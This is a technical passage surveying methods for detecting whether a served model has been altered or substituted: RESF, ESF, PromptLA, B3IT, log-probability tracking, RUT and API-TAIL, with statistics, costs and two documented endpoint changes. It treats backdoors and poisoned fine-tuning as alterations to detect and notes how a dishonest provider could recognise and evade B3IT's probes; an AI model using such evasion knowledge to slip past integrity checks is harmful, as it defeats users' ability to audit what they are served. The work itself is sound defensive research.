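Two more schemes, from a group that includes some of IBSF's designers, extend the approach to language models. Both still use the weights at setup, on the grounds that the owner makes the triggers. Neither can use IBSF's ties directly, because a language model usually draws its next token at random. If ten tokens are equally likely, even an unaltered model will fail to return the recorded token nine times out of ten.

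*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore reverses part of IBSF's objective, searching for prompts whose entropy is low but changes quickly when the weights change. The verifier sends each prompt up to 100 times and compares the returned tokens with the recorded probabilities, allowing for a different temperature. The hardest alterations to detect were small fine-tuning runs using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one prompt detected such a run 32% of the time and five prompts did so 97.8% of the time.

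Five independent prompts would have reached only 85.5%. On the smallest model, the reported false-alarm rate also fell, from 1.52% with one prompt to 0.54% with five. Raising an alarm whenever any one of the five prompts failed would have increased it to about 7.4%, so Hu and colleagues must have combined the results in some other way, perhaps by pooling the evidence. They also adapted Sensitive-Samples and PublicCheck to the smallest model. After an attacker fine-tuned all the model's weights on poisoned data, a single trigger detected the change 15% of the time with Sensitive-Samples and 11% with PublicCheck, compared with 89% for one of Hu and colleagues' own prompts.

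*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. For selected positions in the reply, the owner records every token that the intact model is likely to produce under ordinary settings, and treats any token outside this set as a sign of alteration. The method finds sensitive prompts by maximising the activations in the last hidden layer. Sensitive-Samples, which He and colleagues designed for classifiers, also favoured large activations, but its objective required computing the gradient of a gradient, which made it slow. Maximising the activations directly avoids that step. With five prompts, *ESF* detected fine-tuning, compression and backdoors at least 99.2% of the time.

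## Generative models behind an API: PromptLA and Border Inputs

A customer with only API access cannot make the prompts that *RESF* and *ESF* use, and must check the model from outputs that vary even when nobody has altered it.

### Sampling and numerical noise

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the model picks that token with probability

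P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

This randomness makes the one-mismatch rule unreliable even when the answers are fairly predictable. If an intact model gives the recorded first token a probability of 0.9 on each of ten test prompts, the rule raises a false alarm in about two checks out of three. The verifier has to query the model repeatedly and compare distributions instead. The same applies to image generators, which start each picture from fresh random noise.

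At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated answers to the same prompt, which should be identical, still sometimes differ because floating-point rounding depends on the order of operations. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

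A server handles many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation for each one, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. When the researchers sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log probabilities it returned for tokens fluctuated around their averages. Small fluctuations usually don't change the greedy choice, but they can when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. In a long reply, one changed token alters the text that the model continues from, so everything after it may differ too.

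### PromptLA's comparison of image distributions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PromptLA*, propose what they believe is the first integrity check for text-to-image models. They have in mind a licensee who may use a model only as supplied but fine-tunes it, for instance to add celebrities' faces. The verifier can run the original model but can only query the suspect one. For a given prompt, the comparison works as follows:

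1. The verifier generates one set of images with the suspect model and two separate sets with the original.
2. Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its content.
3. The verifier fits a normal distribution to each set: Q for the suspect model, P and P′ for the original.
4. The verifier computes how far Q is from P, relative to how far P′ is from P:

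β = D(P‖Q) / D(P‖P′) − 1.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The division corrects for random variation, since even two sets from the same model differ a little. If D(P‖Q) is 0.65 and D(P‖P′) is 0.5, then β is 0.3.

Some prompts reveal a given alteration much better than others, and the verifier doesn't know in advance which ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a library of 50 prompts, such as "Lion", and searched it with a learning automaton, which repeatedly tries several options and drops the worst. The search tests five prompts at a time. In each round, it generates five more images per prompt with each model and updates β, reusing the earlier images. From the fifth round on, a statistical test discards any prompt whose average β is significantly below that of the prompt with the highest average. After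 at most ten rounds, the verifier compares the highest average with a threshold of 0.25 or 0.3. If it exceeds the threshold, the verifier reports an alteration; otherwise the search moves on to another five prompts.

PromptLA tests 13 alterations to four models and measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that an altered model scores higher than an intact one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two recommended settings averaged 0.969 and 0.972. The rival methods were classifiers trained to recognise one known alteration, and the best of them averaged 0.722. PromptLA detected every alteration to the three newer models perfectly. It did worst on faint random noise in the weights of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its AUC was 0.73 at one setting and 0.69 at the other.

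The false-alarm rate is much less impressive. An intact Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed the check 10% of the time at one setting and 25% at the other. An intact model has to pass with all ten groups of prompts, so it has ten chances to fail. If the groups were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per group would give an overall rate of about 10%. The statistical test may also discard prompts too readily, because it assumes that the values of β are independent, and reusing images makes them dependent.

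At the setting with fewer false alarms, the test needed an average of 1,645 images to pass an intact model, which would take about 2.3 hours at five seconds per image. This count appears to exclude the original model's images, because the easiest alterations to detect took about 126 images, and five rounds of five prompts with five images per prompt already require 125 from the suspect model alone. At a cent per image, a clean result would cost about $16, compared with half a cent for five classifier triggers at a tenth of a cent each.

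### What makes a Border Input sensitive

A single token per query can be enough to detect a change in a language model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines a Border Input as an input for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds such inputs through the API and checks whether the ties persist.

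If only two tokens are possible and the first token's logit is higher by a gap g, the first token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose an alteration widens the gap by 0.02. The table compares a Border Input, where the gap was 0, with an input where the gap was 1.

| Temperature | Border Input before | Border Input after | Other input before | Other input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
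| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a temperature of 1, the change is hard to detect with either input. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 magnifies the change at the Border Input but makes it undetectable at the other input, because the model then returns the same token every time.

Chauvin and colleagues explain this with two quantities. The Jacobian contains the rates at which the output probabilities change with each weight, so it determines how strong a signal an alteration produces. The Fisher information measures how precisely a single draw reveals those probabilities. With two tokens, an alteration that widens the gap by a small amount d changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d/T. A draw has variance p(1 − p), and the Fisher information is one divided by that. The squared signal-to-noise ratio per query is therefore

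SNR² = [p(1 − p)d/T]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)d²/T².

For a full vocabulary, they write it as hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh. Here h is the direction the weights move, J is the Jacobian, and F is the covariance matrix of one draw, whose inverse is the Fisher information.

At an exact tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at any temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove both results for any number of tokens and call the difference a phase transition. The exception is an alteration that raises all the tied logits equally, which preserves the tie. A random change to the weights almost never does this.

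Their formula for the best possible test also shows how many queries a lower temperature saves. With d = 0.02, SNR² is 0.0001 at a temperature of 1 and 1 at a temperature of 0.01. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that misses the change 1% of the time needs about 158,000 queries at the higher temperature and 16 at the lower one. The figure of 16 is slightly too low, because the formula assumes a small change in the probabilities and the change at the lower temperature is large.

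### Finding ties and testing them

Two logits should almost never be exactly equal, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A system that keeps logits in bfloat16, for example, can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so two high scores often round to the same value. Numerical noise then tips the choice one way or the other. B3IT therefore uses the noise that undermines simpler tests:

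1. The verifier sends many random one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available and looks only at the first token of each answer.
2. The verifier keeps the prompts that produced more than one answer.
3. The verifier sends each of these another 50 times and records how often each token appears.
4. Later, the verifier sends them again a few times and compares the answers with the record.

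None of these steps needs weights or probabilities. Three tries per prompt takes the fewest queries on average unless more than three quarters of the prompts are Border Inputs, but the difference from two tries is small. If 1% of the prompts are Border Inputs, finding one takes an average of 400 queries with two tries, 399 with three and 456 with four.

The method's dependence on noise could become a weakness. Engineers have proposed software whose results don't depend on the batch, and a provider that adopted it might always break a tie the same way. The verifier could then raise the temperature slightly, which makes Border Inputs easier to find but less sensitive to alterations.

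The basic test raises an alarm if a token appears in the record but not in the later answers, or the other way round. With k equally likely tied tokens, n₁ recorded answers and n₂ later ones, the probability of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

For two tied tokens, 50 recorded answers and three later ones, the bound is 25%, because an unaltered model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five prompts, at least one would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Using ten later answers per prompt instead of three would reduce that 76% to about 1%.

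If the tie breaks completely and only one token remains, the test misses the alteration only if all 50 recorded answers were that token, which has a probability of 2^−50. A partial break is harder to detect. If one token's probability rises to 0.881, three answers are identical 69% of the time, so a test with a single prompt often misses the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test can do much better than theirs in the simplest case, in which a two-way tie breaks completely. With n answers at each stage, any test's probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 2^−(n+1). For their test the sum is at most ten times that, so the best possible test would need at most about three fewer answers per stage.

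The experiments used a graded score instead of the all-or-nothing rule. The score is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers, averaged over the prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets. If the record is split evenly between A and B, new answers of A, A and B give a distance of 1/6, while three A's give 1/2. An alarm that required an average of 1/2 over five such prompts would go off by chance once in 1,024 checks.

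### Laboratory tests and the 30-fold saving

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They altered the models using TinyChange, a benchmark from the log-probability paper that produces variants of a model in graded steps. Its alterations include fine-tuning on 1 to 4,096 examples, deleting weights and adding random noise to them. Of the 20,000 one-token prompts tested on each model, between 105 and 1,182 (0.5% to 6%) were Border Inputs.

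They chose five prompts with three answers each, which makes 15 queries per check. The main rival was model equality testing (MET), which compares two collections of replies by how many positions they differ in. Repeating each check hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices gives these results:

| Method | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| MET at temperature zero, similar budget | $2.20 | 0.61 |
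| MET at temperature zero, larger budget | $67 | 0.88 |

The reported 30-fold saving is the ratio of $67 to $2.20, and it applies only to the repeated checks. Finding Border Inputs during setup took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. With 250 more requests to make the record, the setup would cost about as much as five days of hourly checks. For one endpoint, $67 a year is a small expense, but for all 131 endpoints in the later survey, the saving would be about $8,500 a year at those prices.

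B3IT was still fairly good at detecting fine-tuning on a single example, with an AUC of 0.87. But an AUC does not measure how many false alarms a customer would get, because that depends on the threshold. With hourly checks, even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,024 would produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so a customer needs to see a change persist before acting on it.

### Live endpoints

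For the survey, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the survey is weak evidence about the largest commercial models. With up to 2,000 prompts, they found at least one Border Input on 78% of the endpoints and the full set of five on 69%. The endpoints with Border Inputs included some that serve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so cost more to test. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

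Whether an endpoint has detectable ties depends on both the model and how the provider runs it. An earlier search for Border Inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found dozens on Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

They monitored 53 endpoints from that earlier search daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. A provider's public changelog directly confirms one of these changes, and the researchers think another entry may explain two more. The other five could be real changes or false alarms, and the researchers do not report how often unaltered live endpoints would trigger the rule.

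The rate is roughly 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues found a lower rate using log-probability tracking. They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, which ran 147 of the endpoints, they found 36 likely changes, or about 1.2 per endpoint per year. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the gap doesn't show which method is more reliable.

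### Tests that need more access or more text

Log-probability tracking is even cheaper. The verifier sends "x" ten times, requests one token each time, and averages the log probability of each token the API lists. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between these averages and those from ten earlier responses. To check whether the difference exceeds normal noise, the verifier repeatedly shuffles all 20 responses into two random groups and counts how often these groups differ at least as much as the original two.

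Hourly log probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while MET at its original settings could do so only when half the weights were deleted. *Log Probability Tracking* reports a cost of $146 a year and an AUC of 0.67 for MET, so the tuned version of MET in the B3IT study was a stronger baseline. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also finds that log probabilities give stronger guarantees than text alone. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

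Tests of a model's identity need a genuine copy to compare with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes RUT, which ranks the API's reply among replies from a local copy of the model the API claims to serve. If the verifier generates 100 local replies and the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. Over many prompts, an uneven spread of ranks suggests a different model.

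Zhu and colleagues report that RUT detects quantization, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution better than earlier methods. *API-TAIL* tested adapted versions of RUT and MET under stricter conditions, with thresholds high enough to tolerate a range of settings that an honest provider might use. When a tenth of 200 requests went to the main substitute model, neither method ever detected the substitution.

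*API-TAIL* adjusts for the host's settings by finding the temperature at which the batch as a whole is about as surprising as text generated by the local copy. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In one of the four test conditions, an endpoint failed if more than seven of 200 replies exceeded that limit. Setting the threshold without accounting for repetition penalties made the test wrongly flag the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

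The next table sets B3IT beside these methods and *ESF*, which Chauvin and colleagues name as one that needs the weights.

| Method | Needed at setup | Needed from the endpoint | What an alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ESF* | The intact model's weights | A few replies | The served model differs from the intact one |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier answers from the endpoint | Log probabilities of one token, ten times | The endpoint has changed |
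| MET | Replies from a trusted source or from the endpoint earlier | Many replies of up to 50 tokens | The two sources differ |
| RUT | A local copy of the named model | One reply per prompt | The endpoint differs from the copy |
| *API-TAIL* | A local copy that gives full probabilities | One reply per prompt, 200 in the main test | Some replies come from another model |
| B3IT | Earlier answers from the endpoint | One token per query, 15 queries | The endpoint has changed |

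### Two documented cases

Together AI, a hosting company, published the changelog entry that confirmed one of B3IT's alarms. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who did not read the changelog could keep requesting the old model and receive answers from the new one.

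In the other case, nobody intended a change. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A fault that affects only some requests is hard for B3IT to detect. If faulty servers always returned token A where healthy ones split evenly between A and B, the overall share of A would rise only from 50% to 58%. Detecting that would take about 600 answers, though fewer would be enough if the faulty servers returned a token that had never appeared before.

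### A changed endpoint and a misnamed one

An alarm from B3IT or log-probability tracking means that something affecting the answers has changed since the verifier made the record. The change could be in the weights, but it could also be in the software, the GPUs or the system prompt (hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request). Like any check whose baseline comes from the endpoint, these methods do not show which model is answering, so a provider that served a substitute from the start would pass.

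Chauvin and colleagues' survey suggests that finding Border Inputs on a genuine copy and looking for the same ties at the endpoint would be a poor test of identity. When two providers served the same model, a tie at one raised the odds of a tie at the other by a factor of only 2.4, compared with 1.07 for different models. Two honest hosts would therefore disagree on many of the prompts.

Identity tests tolerate such differences between hosts, so they miss some changes that a customer would care about. *API-TAIL* passed endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit weights in nearly every audit. It also often failed to distinguish that model from its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. When the predecessor ran on the developer's own platform and gave long replies, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits, even when the predecessor answered a quarter of 400 requests.

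A failed identity test is stronger evidence that a service misnames its model than a poor benchmark score is. In their audit of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues treat differences in accuracy, safety or speed only as signs that a service does not reproduce the official one. Even when a fingerprint matches another model, they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent. They warn that the model behind an endpoint may change after the endpoint passes.

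For a published model, a customer could check the endpoint's identity once against a genuine copy and then monitor it with B3IT. This would work best with providers that change models openly or by accident, because B3IT repeats the same one-token prompts at the lowest temperature, and a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern. Chauvin and colleagues did not test B3IT against such a provider. RUT avoids recognisable patterns, but the customer has to run a copy of the model to use it.
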